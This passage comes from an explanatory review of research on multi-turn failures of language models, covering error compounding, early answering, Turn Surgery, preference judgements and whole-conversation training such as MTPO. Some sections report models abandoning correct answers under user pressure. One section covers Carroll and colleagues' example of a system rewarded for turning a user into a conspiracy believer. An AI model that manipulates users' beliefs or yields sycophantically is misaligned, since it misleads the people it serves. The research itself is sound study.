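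### Newer models and real patients

By early 2026, Laban's team had repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The real improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the 33% as a loss relative to the bullet list, while the 39% was relative to the full instruction. The original loss relative to the bullet list was about 36%.

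*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the same idea to models that look up documents before answering. Most became less accurate, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. In some systems, part of the loss came from rewording the question as conversational clues, not from the number of turns.

Simulating users who give one fact per turn tests only a narrow kind of conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used real follow-up questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer patients. Five models answered the questions from 238 threads, one question at a time, and GPT-4o scored each reply by comparing it with the physician's. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3.

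Errors also came in clusters. After a wrong answer, GPT-5 got the next question wrong 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% after a correct one. Earlier errors may have caused later ones, but the same pattern would appear if some patients had puzzling illnesses that made every question in their threads hard.

To separate these explanations, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier replies with the physicians' own. If the models' own mistakes had been hurting their performance, the physicians' replies should have improved it. Instead, GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, from 59.0 to 50.0, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also got worse. Claude Haiku improved by 3.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar gain, but it could have been due to chance. Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are mostly just harder.

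This is close to a direct test of the compounding argument, which depends on a model making few errors on an expert's histories and more on its own. Three of the five models made more errors on the expert's histories than on their own. A difference in style might partly explain this, since the physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386. A model that copies the transcript's short style is more likely to leave out a warning that the scoring rules require.

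### Taking out the model's earlier replies

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether a model's own words hurt its later answers, by removing them from real conversations in two public collections. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered each user message with the full transcript and with various shortened versions, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

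Replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text. Removing the replies and keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly. The models needed so little of the transcript partly because 36.4% of the user messages made sense on their own. On the word problems that Laban's team had split into pieces, leaving out the model's replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

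Huang and colleagues also looked for what they call context pollution, in which wrong or irrelevant content from an earlier reply reappears in a later one. In one conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for drawing maps of complex data, and later for code using a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and flagged 14.3% for pollution. The flagged replies came from 39% of the conversations.

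Long transcripts can confuse models whatever they contain. To check whether length alone caused the failures, the team replaced the earlier replies in 96 flagged cases with equally long passages from Wikipedia or unrelated computer code. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and Claude no longer flagged any of the cases. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies.

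Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the content of the replies causes the problem, and it does make length an unlikely explanation. But the test's design partly guarantees this result, since a model cannot repeat a UMAP setting that is no longer in the transcript. The test also doesn't show that the new answers were better overall. Some flags might have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered the unchanged transcript a second time.

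Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, addressed some of these problems in a larger experiment. They tested five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B) on 627 of Laban's instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores were lower in a conversation than in a single message by 0.137 for Luna, 0.164 for Grok, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek and 0.224 for Qwen. Grok had the best single-message score, but its score fell more than Luna's, so a model that handles complete instructions well won't necessarily do as well in conversation.

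The team then took 2,973 finished conversations, kept every user message, replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. The average score rose by 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577. This is only about a seventh of the average loss, which might suggest that the models' own earlier replies contribute little to their failures.

The small average combines large gains and large losses. Removing the earlier replies raised scores on function calls by 0.223, with gains for all five models, but lowered scores on Python functions by 0.133, with losses for four of the five. Across all tasks, DeepSeek's score fell by 0.149, while the other four models gained. On the pass-or-fail tasks, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones (14.7%) into failures, raising the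 success rate from 69% to 75%.

The 0.027 is a net effect, because deleting a reply removes both its mistakes and anything useful in it. In a programming task, the earlier replies usually include a draft that needs only a small change, which may be why deleting them did harm there. Deleting a clarifying question can also make the user's answer meaningless. For example, if a tutor asks whether the student expanded the bracket first and the student says "yes", the edited transcript shows only "Acknowledged" and "yes".

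The experiment also does not compare familiar histories with unfamiliar ones, which is the comparison that matters for the theory of distribution shift. Few training conversations are likely to contain an assistant that answers "Acknowledged" to everything, so the edited transcripts are probably less like the training data than the model's own mistakes were.

Shorter transcripts don't explain the gains. In 264 conversations, Li and colleagues replaced the original replies with either a single "Acknowledged" or the same word repeated to match the original length. Scores rose by 0.069 with the short version and 0.068 with the long one.

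### Changing one reply at a time

If some earlier replies help and others hurt, editing them individually is a better experiment. Li and colleagues call this Turn Surgery. They replace one assistant reply with "Acknowledged" and leave everything before it unchanged. The model then regenerates all its later replies to the same user messages. Repeating this for each reply before the final one shows which of them affected the outcome.

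For the snowball problem, the edit might remove the premature answer of 3 hours. The transcript would then contain no solution to defend or patch when the message about melting arrives, so the model may solve the problem from the beginning.

The team applied the procedure to 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than it did with the full instruction. In 63.7% of them, at least one edit improved the final score. In 48.4% of the pass-or-fail tasks, a single edit turned failure into success. In an average conversation, 31.5% of the edits helped, 10.8% hurt and 57.6% made no difference.

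In Turn Surgery, two-thirds of the conversations that one edit could improve had several replies where an edit helped, so there was often no single fatal mistake. Helpful edits were hardly more common at the start than at the end. These results only partly fit Laban and colleagues' description of models taking a wrong turn and getting lost.

These percentages need some correction, because the team had selected conversations that went badly. A model that answered again could do better by luck alone, and about six edits per conversation gave it several chances. The models weren't fully consistent even at temperature zero. When the team repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

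Li and colleagues therefore added an unedited replay for 40 of Qwen's conversations. They kept the original reply, had the model generate everything after it again, and compared the result with the edited version. The edited versions still scored higher, by 0.085 on average (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.154). Of 219 edits, 57 beat the unedited replay, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference. Without this control, the average gain across the full set of 237 conversations was 0.148. Chance probably accounts for part of that larger figure, but subtracting one number from the other wouldn't show how much, because the sets of conversations differ.

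They ran the same kind of check on deleting all the earlier replies. For these 40 conversations, deletion beat a fresh answer with the full transcript by 0.358. The gain was only 0.027 in the main experiment, but these 40 conversations had all gone badly, so deletion removed little useful content. For Qwen, at least, its own earlier replies contributed to the failure in many of the failed conversations.

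All these replays use recorded user messages. If the tutor's wrong diagnosis is removed from the transcript, a real student might write something different next, and the experiment doesn't account for that. The paper also notes that Turn Surgery finds harmful replies only after the fact, by trying the edits and scoring the results, so a chatbot couldn't use it to clean up a live conversation.

### When errors lead to more errors

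In Turn Surgery, the content of each reply varies freely, so it is hard to tell why a reply did harm. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a much simpler task. The model gets a dictionary that maps common words to numbers. At each turn the user names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. The task involves no planning, missing information or ambiguity.

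If a model gets 99% of such steps right and its errors are independent, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. The models' accuracy fell as they went on, so they did worse than this kind of calculation suggests. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors by the fifteenth turn.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

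Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a transcript full of arithmetic errors contains another error. This is worse than ordinary distribution shift, where a model only lacks practice with certain situations, because here the model has learned from ordinary text that mistakes tend to follow other mistakes.

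Making the models larger didn't fix the problem. The thinking versions of Qwen3, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer, were unaffected even when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong. This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can stop a model from repeating its own errors.

The thinking models also differ in other ways, however. Their earlier reasoning is removed from the transcript after each turn, and they seem to work out each new answer without using the old ones. The effect also weakened in ordinary models when Sinha and colleagues removed the earlier history. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step or to check their answers did not eliminate it. Training may therefore matter, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of working out each answer afresh. Reinforcement learning for reasoning also usually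 rewards answers that a program can check, so its success is not necessarily evidence for training on preferences.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result within single replies. Researchers planted errors in a model's reasoning and let it continue. Every model corrected some of the errors, but success rates fell by an average of 78.1% for models under 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for larger ones. Only DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, avoided a substantial drop.

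R1 did no better than other models in Laban's conversations, though. In the arithmetic tasks, the model has all the information it needs, so more careful thinking can find the right answer. In Laban's conversations, the user may not yet have mentioned a necessary detail, such as the melting snowballs, and more thinking then produces more guesses. Laban and colleagues found that the reasoning models' replies were 33% longer than the others', and that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions about what the user wanted.

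Agents that operate websites and desktop programs can also recover from mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded tasks and checked whether the agent fixed each one without help. The agents fixed 725 (52%), often within a few steps. One agent booking a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the problem a step later and went back to the airline's page. GPT-5 recovered from 33% of its errors on web tasks, while three other models recovered from between 46% and 66% of theirs on mostly desktop tasks.

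These rates fall between the theory's two extremes, in which an agent either never recovers or recovers at once. Chatbots may recover less often, because they get less feedback on their mistakes. An agent that types in the wrong box sees the wrong page on its screen, whereas a chatbot tutor that expands a bracket wrongly finds out only if the student objects.

### Answering too early

Laban and colleagues' simulated users rarely objected when a model guessed wrongly. They usually just supplied the next fact. This matters for the rival explanation that models fail because they answer before they know enough.

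On the programming and word-problem tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher when they waited. The comparison is observational, and models may wait longer on the kinds of problems they are better at, so waiting may not have caused the whole difference. The result is consistent with the drop at the second message, because a model can guess wrong on the first turn, before there is any earlier reply to build on.

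It barely helped to tell the models that users might leave out details and that asking for clarification was allowed. GPT-4o's average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2 with these instructions.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that early answers are a reasonable response to how developers train models. Preference training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies, so a model learns to guess what a typical user would want instead of asking. If the user then adds a detail without comment, they may mean it as a correction, but the model treats it as approval to continue. The researchers therefore put a second model between the user and the assistant to rewrite the conversation so far as one complete instruction. This substantially improves the assistant's performance without changing its weights.

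Liu and colleagues also claim that better training alone could not close the gap, because the user's messages leave out information the model needs. This is true early in the conversation, but by the last turn of Laban's test the transcript contains every requirement, and the same models succeed when they get those sentences as a list. The remaining difficulty is using information the model already has, and training could in principle reduce it.

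Users can also mislead a model with their own mistakes. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me!*, gave 17 models multiple-choice medical questions and had the user suggest the wrong options one after another. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, final accuracy was 16 percentage points lower on average than when the models saw all the options at once. The models gave up correct answers even though their earlier replies contained no error. Guo and colleagues connect this to earlier research that attributes models' tendency to agree with users partly to RLHF.

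If preference training encourages models to guess early and give in to users, it causes some of the failures in these experiments that it is supposed to prevent. The chat models tested had already been through reinforcement learning or preference tuning as well as supervised fine-tuning, so their failures can't be attributed to supervised learning alone. The experiments can't show how many failures came from each stage of training. To find that out, researchers would have to run the same conversations on one model before and after each stage.

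The TurnWise experiments come closest to this. The preference-tuned version of the small Olmo model lost slightly less performance in conversation than the supervised-only version, but the experiments did not require either version to recover from its own mistakes.

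## Why the goal of a conversation is hard to specify

Training can discourage a model from answering too early only if the training signal is higher for a useful question than for a guess. That depends on how the developer defines a good conversation. The usual argument for learning from preferences is that people can recognise a good conversation even though nobody can write a formula for one. Formulas miss a lot, but people's judgements also depend on who they are and how much of the conversation they see.

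### Recorded examples and hand-written rewards

A developer who trains on demonstrations doesn't have to define the goal. Transcripts of a good tutor include habits that the tutor might struggle to describe, such as knowing when to let a student think, but they don't show which habits mattered. The supervised loss can also penalize a good reply that is worded differently from the transcript as much as a wrong one.

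Vague replies that fit almost any conversation do well under this loss. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, noted that models trained this way often answer "I don't know", because such replies are common in the data and compatible with many messages. They wrote a reward by hand instead:

r = 0.25 · r₁ + 0.25 · r₂ + 0.5 · r₃.

The term r₁ measures how easy a reply is to answer. It is high when a supervised model assigns low probability to eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", as the next message. r₂ rewards new information. It is −log of the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of a speaker's last two turns, so it is 0 if the representations are identical and 0.69 if the similarity is 0.5. r₃ measures coherence. It is the log-probability of the reply given the previous two turns plus the log-probability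 of the previous turn given the reply, each divided by length.

Two copies of the model talked to each other for up to five turns, and training increased the total reward. Human judges then compared the trained model with a baseline trained only for coherence. They preferred the new model's single replies 40% of the time and the baseline's 36% of the time, but for five-turn conversations they preferred the new model 72% of the time and the baseline 12%.

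The formula still missed obvious faults. The new model replied to "What's your full name?" with "What's yours?", which is easy to answer but doesn't help the person who asked. In some conversations, the two copies repeatedly asked each other's name and age. The formula penalised only similarity between consecutive turns, so it didn't penalise alternating between the two questions. Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that human feedback would be better.

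### Task success and user ratings

If a conversation has a checkable purpose, a developer can reward success and ignore style, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tests models on 209 Chinese-language tasks of 12 to 76 turns, with 6,317 criteria in total, about 30 per task. It reports both partial credit and the share of tasks in which a model meets every requirement, because partial credit can hide an error that makes the answer unusable. The two scores can differ widely. If each task had 30 criteria and a model had an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it would average 95% partial credit but complete only about 21% of the tasks.

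Task success also doesn't measure how the model reached the result. A tutor who solves the equation for the student gets a full score for a correct final answer, although the student may have learned nothing. A test a week later would measure learning better, but few chatbot developers can give their users one.

Users can rate these things themselves, but they use rating scales differently. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied 90 people's ratings of 6,474 chatbot replies about recipes, gifts, travel and learning new skills. Scores from general-purpose AI judges correlated with the users' own at only 0.13 to 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. A judge given a summary of the user's earlier ratings reached 0.36, but reusing the score from the closest match in the same user's history reached 0.33. Much of the improvement may therefore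 have come from knowing how generous each user was.

Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) found that crowdworkers' ratings depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because different workers were available, so they had to test all their models at the same time to compare them fairly. Asking people which of two replies or conversations they prefer avoids some of this problem, because a generous judge and a harsh one can still agree on which is better.

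### When annotators see only the next reply

Most preference data consist of comparisons between single replies, as in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators can make these comparisons quickly and notice small differences in wording or accuracy, but they choose before seeing what either reply leads to.

Suppose a student writes to a tutor, "I keep getting these equations wrong. What am I doing?" Suppose also that 60% of students who send this message expand brackets wrongly and 40% make sign errors. The tutor can explain brackets immediately or ask to see some of the student's working. The scores below are invented and are out of 10.

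| Tutor's first reply | First reply alone | Whole conversation, bracket errors | Whole conversation, sign errors | Average over whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains brackets | 7 | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Asks to see some working | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

The explanation scores 3 points higher than the question with turn-level feedback, but 1.8 points lower with conversation-level feedback. The question isn't always the better choice, because it uses up a turn for every student. If a share p of the students have trouble with brackets, the explanation scores 2 + 7p on average, which is higher than the question's score of 8 when p is above 86%.

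An annotator could rate the question higher without seeing the rest of the conversation, but they would have to predict both the student's answer and what the model would do with it. The question has little value if the model ignores the student's working and explains brackets anyway.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that chatbots seldom ask clarifying questions because annotators judged responses one turn at a time. They tested an alternative on short factual questions, many of which had several acceptable answers. For each acceptable answer, they simulated a user who wanted it. The user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then answered. They scored the clarifying question by the share of users who got the answer they wanted.

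They trained three small models with DPO on these scores. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same candidate questions, scored instead by a reward model fitted to 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The figures below are F1 scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how well the models' answers matched the ones users wanted.

| Base model | Supervised training only | Plus single-turn preferences | Plus scores from the later answer |
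|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one exchange ahead produced better questions for all three models. Part of the advantage may come from the list of correct answers used to score the later answer, which the reward model didn't have. These models asked a question every time. A version of the Llama 2 model that could choose whether to ask scored only 24.3. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, barely better than the 52.1% for random choices.

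Some preference data discourage questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) examined UltraFeedback, a public set of machine-generated comparisons, and found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. The researchers also had a model write the supporter's next message at each point in 100 emotional-support conversations between people, and checked whether it asked follow-up and clarifying questions in the same places as the human supporter. The longer they trained the model with DPO on UltraFeedback, the less closely the placement of its questions matched the human's, while the amount of supervised training made no clear difference.

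Those models are old, but newer ones have the same habit. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can often tell that a query is ambiguous but still answer as if it were fully specified. The paper attributes this to reward signals, which would mean that the failure to ask clarifying questions comes more from a lack of incentive than a lack of ability.

### Comparing whole conversations

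Annotators who compare finished conversations don't have to guess what each reply will lead to. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* gives the example of a seller whose opening price looks too high by itself but makes sense as part of a bargaining strategy.

People who read a finished transcript can miss other things, though. Smith's team compared two ways of choosing between chatbots. Crowdworkers either chatted with a bot for six turns, picking between two models' replies each time, or read two finished conversations and picked the better speaker. Two of the models differed only in that one had extra training on dialogue. Workers in the live chats preferred that model's replies 80% of the time, and after the opening turn it won more turns than its rival in 93% of conversations. Workers who read transcripts favoured it in 70% of their judgements, and in 54%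 when asked which speaker sounded more human. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is more obvious to a person in the middle of a conversation.

The pattern reversed slightly for a large and a small version of the same chatbot. The larger one won 48% of the choices between replies but 56% of the comparisons between transcripts. Small differences may show only over several turns.

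Comparing two long transcripts takes much more work than comparing two replies, so few datasets contain such comparisons. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and of longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. A reward model trained on them learns little about judging consistency across a conversation. The paper's method, Multi-Step Instruction Contrast, creates pairs that differ over several turns and needs no human annotators.

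The method uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to continue the opening of an existing conversation in two versions, writing both the user's and the assistant's messages for up to five turns. In the preferred version, the assistant answers normally. In the rejected version, it changes each user request into a related but slightly different one and answers that one well. The team added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 standard ones and used them to train a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B.

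In a test of the MUSIC reward model, another model wrote two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns, and the reward model picked one to continue with. Gemini 1.5 Pro generally chose the resulting conversations over those guided by a reward model fitted to the standard pairs alone. The advantage tended to grow with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, a mainly single-turn test of reward models, also rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%.

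These results support training on conversation pairs that differ over several turns, but not conclusively. The same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the training conversations and judged the results, so the reward model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. The baseline also had fewer examples, and the team didn't test whether 31,000 extra final-turn pairs would have helped as much. The rejected assistant gives a poor reply at every turn, so a judge could often pick the better conversation from any single turn. Such pairs don't teach a reward model that a reply that looks worse at first, such as a clarifying question, can lead to a better conversation.

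### How well judges agree

Preference data are only as good as the judgements in them, and people often disagree when judging conversations. In *What is wrong with you?* (2022), three crowdworkers rated each chatbot reply in 119 conversations that averaged eight turns. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each reply, and all five agreed only about a quarter of the time.

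In some recent tests, AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) analysed four-turn conversations in which the user disputes what the model wrote. Two human experts had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.54 on what became of the disputed claim, and an AI judge and a human had 0.52. AI judges do worse on vaguer qualities. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the best judge's ratings had a correlation with human ratings of 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, though the test used only 50 samples. That judge was Claude Opus 4.5.

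AI judges are least reliable on the conversations where annotators disagree most, which are also the ones where a developer has the least idea what people want. In the test with five annotators, the AI judge's agreement with them was 0.93 on yes-or-no judgements where all five agreed, and it fell as they disagreed more.

A judge that is unreliable on single conversations can still be useful for comparing systems. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of 360 conversations with coding assistants. Agreement on coherence was only moderate, but where people clearly preferred one system to another, the AI judge ranked the two the same way 84.3% of the time. Averaging over many conversations reduces random errors but doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as favoring long replies.

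There is less evidence about very long conversations, in which a judge must remember at turn fifty what the user asked for at turn two. *PRMB* (2026), a test of reward models on multi-session counselling, notes that earlier tests mostly use short texts or brief exchanges. *Ask or Answer* (2026) reports agreement of 0.63 to 0.78 between three trained annotators on health advice given over several turns. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.57 with an AI judge's scores. The annotators had practised on ten examples, which may explain why they agreed more than crowdworkers usually do.

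### What comparisons leave undecided

Even perfectly accurate comparisons would not settle whose preferences count. In the invented tutoring example, students with bracket errors prefer the explanation, by 9 points to 8, while students with sign errors prefer the question, by 8 points to 2. If everyone votes, the explanation wins with 60% of the vote, although the question has the higher average score. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these votes would score the explanation 0.41 higher, because the votes don't record that the first group's preference is worth one point and the second group's six. Zhang and colleagues avoid majority labels for a similar reason and instead count how many of the different users get the answer they wanted.

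A group's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three judges rank three tutoring conversations from best to worst. The first judge's order is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Giving each conversation a single score cannot represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

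A reward model will still assign scores. If the developer collected only the comparisons of A with B and of B with C, the Bradley–Terry fit would put A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It would predict that A beats C 80% of the time, but A beats C only a third of the time. If the developer collected all three comparisons in equal numbers, the fit would give A, B and C the same score and predict a 50% preference for every pair.

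For this reason, Shani and colleagues drop the assumption that a hidden score lies behind the preferences. They look for a policy that no other policy beats:

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

This is a Nash equilibrium: in game theory, a position from which no player can gain by switching. In the example, it is a policy that produces A, B and C a third of the time each and wins half its comparisons against any rival. It avoids a false ranking but doesn't pick a best conversation. Examples like this are easy to construct and don't show how often cycles occur in real judgements.

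Developers also need many whole-conversation comparisons to find out which reply made the difference. Suppose a better second reply raises a tutor's chance of winning such a comparison from 50% to only 55%, because so much else affects the result. A developer needs about 400 comparisons to distinguish 55% from chance. If annotators who compare only the two replies prefer the better one 80% of the time, about 11 comparisons are enough. Turn-level feedback therefore requires far fewer comparisons for faults that are visible immediately.

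People may not weigh all turns equally. In Smith's six-turn conversations, workers' final ratings were more closely related to their opinions of later replies than of earlier ones. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) also found that later turns mattered more. Its average turn ratings matched the overall scores of outside raters reasonably well, but not those of participants. The paper suggests that participants forget parts of a spoken conversation, while outside raters can reread it.

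A judge can give more information than a single verdict. *RankJudge* (2026) tests AI judges on pairs of conversations, one of which contains exactly one bad reply. The judge has to choose the better conversation, identify the turn with the bad reply and name the type of fault. If judges can do this reliably, developers could compare whole conversations and still know which reply was bad.

### Preferences that the conversation changes

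All these methods assume that people want the same things at the end of a conversation as at the beginning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when people's preferences change. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. At the start, Bob would rate being shown them at −100. Once he is a believer, he rates each further showing at +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, the total for showing him conspiracy theories at each of H steps depends on whether it is calculated from his ratings before or after he becomes a believer.

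| Whose preferences count | Total over H steps | Total for H = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100H | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | 100(H − 2) | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 100H | 300 |

If the system is judged by Bob's preferences at the end, it is rewarded for converting him, even with a single step. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF works similarly, because annotators judge the output after reading it. Using his preferences at the start isn't safe either. If Bob is already a believer when the developer records his preferences, the system is rewarded for keeping him a believer, even if he later begins to have doubts.

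Changing the horizon reduces some kinds of influence and makes others worse. A system that optimizes only one step ahead has no incentive to spend several turns changing someone's mind, but it is rewarded for clickbait, which gets attention now and reduces trust later. A longer horizon would take that loss of trust into account.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found flaws in all of them. Some reward undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. Under one of the cautious objectives, a policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might come to have, which rules out everything except inaction in Bob's case.

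These examples are deliberately simple, and an annotator who reads someone else's conversation won't necessarily be changed by it as the user was. The problem is most direct when users rate their own conversations at the end. A tutor can't avoid this problem by not influencing students, because students come partly to be influenced. A student who starts out thinking algebra is pointless and ends up interested in it will rate the tutor highly, and most people would accept that rating. Carroll and colleagues note that welcome and unwelcome influence can be mathematically identical, so a developer has to decide which changes are acceptable before using the ratings.

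## Training on comparisons of whole conversations

Comparing two finished conversations doesn't show the developer which replies to change. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* introduces Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), an algorithm that identifies them by estimating after each turn how likely the conversation is to be preferred. In one experiment with a simulated teacher and student, an AI judge preferred the MTPO model's conversations to those of a supervised fine-tuned model 96% of the time. This isn't decisive evidence for reinforcement learning, because the supervised model was trained mostly on examples of bad teaching.

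### From one verdict to every turn

Training starts from the supervised model, which also serves as the reference policy π₀. Each round has four steps.

1. The current policy πₜ holds two separate conversations from the same starting point, such as the same topic and the same kind of student.
2. A preference model reads both finished transcripts and gives the probability that the first is better.
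3. A value function, which is another trained network, estimates from an unfinished transcript how likely the conversation is to win.
4. The update makes replies that raised this estimate more likely, with a KL penalty for moving away from π₀.

Suppose the value function estimates that a tutor has a 50% chance of a favorable judgment. The tutor asks to see the student's working, the student sends it, and the estimate rises to 60%. The tutor's request gets credit for roughly that 10-point increase, even if the conversation isn't judged until eight turns later.

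In the notation used so far, the value of reply yₕ after history sₕ is

Qₜ(sₕ, yₕ) = E[P(finished conversation ≻ πₜ) − β · Σ KL(πₜ ‖ π₀)],

where the sum covers turn h and all later turns. The first term is the probability that the finished conversation beats a fresh one by the same policy. The fresh conversation starts from the beginning and doesn't share the history sₕ. If the tutor expanded a bracket wrongly in the first reply, its later repair competes with conversations in which nothing went wrong. All histories from one starting point are therefore on a common scale, which comparisons between two replies to the same history cannot provide.

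Because the opponent is the current policy itself, the standard rises as the tutor improves. Researchers call this self-play. The update rule is

πₜ₊₁(y | s) ∝ π₀(y | s)^(βη) · πₜ(y | s)^(1 − βη) · exp(η · Qₜ(s, y)),

where η is the step size and ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The first factor pulls the policy back toward the reference, the second keeps it near its previous version, and the third favours replies that lead to wins.

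Suppose the reference tutor opens with a question 10% of the time and with an explanation otherwise, and conversations that open with the question beat the others 70% of the time. Against this tutor, a conversation that opens with the question wins 68% of the time and one that opens with the explanation wins 48%. With β = 0.1 and η = 2, the first update raises the share of questions from 10% to 14% and the second raises it to 19%. The share levels off at 45%, or at 86% if β is 0.05. The policy is then proportional to π₀ · exp(Q/β), which is the RLHF optimum with a probability of winning in place of the reward.

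Shani and colleagues prove that the policy converges to this point when the algorithm can store a separate probability for every reply to every history. The guarantee is too weak to explain their experiments. For ten turns and β = 0.01, even on its most favourable assumptions, the theorem allows a KL divergence of 64 from the target after 50,000 updates, which is more than the limit of 50 that another result in the paper gives for the untrained reference policy. Their neural-network version also drops the term that keeps each policy near the previous one.

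### An opponent that improves and a score that doesn't

Training settles at a Nash equilibrium, a tutor that no rival can beat more than half the time once the KL penalty is applied to both. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed this target for single replies, and MTPO extends it to conversations.

RLHF maximises a fixed score from a reward model. Munos and colleagues point out that this score depends on which responses were in the data, much as a chess player's rating depends on the opponents. A preference model takes both responses as input, so in principle its output doesn't depend on where they came from. This difference matters more as training moves the policy away from the data.

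The two targets can also differ when people have conflicting preferences. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one group prefers answer B to A, a second prefers A to C, a third prefers C to B, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a reward model gives A the highest score, so a policy that maximises this score always answers A, even though B beats A in 65% of comparisons. The Nash policy gives A and B 35% of the time each and C 30% of the time. If the first group grew to slightly more than a third, the reward-maximising policy would switch completely from A to B, while the Nash policy's probabilities would change by only a few percentage points.

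A win rate, like a majority vote, ignores how much better or worse each outcome is. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives the example of an action that always scores 0 and another that scores 1 with 90% probability and −20 otherwise. Learning from comparisons favours the second action, which wins 90% of the time, although its average score is −1.1. Similarly, MTPO could favour a tutor that is slightly better for nine students in ten and terrible for the tenth.

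### The teacher and student experiment

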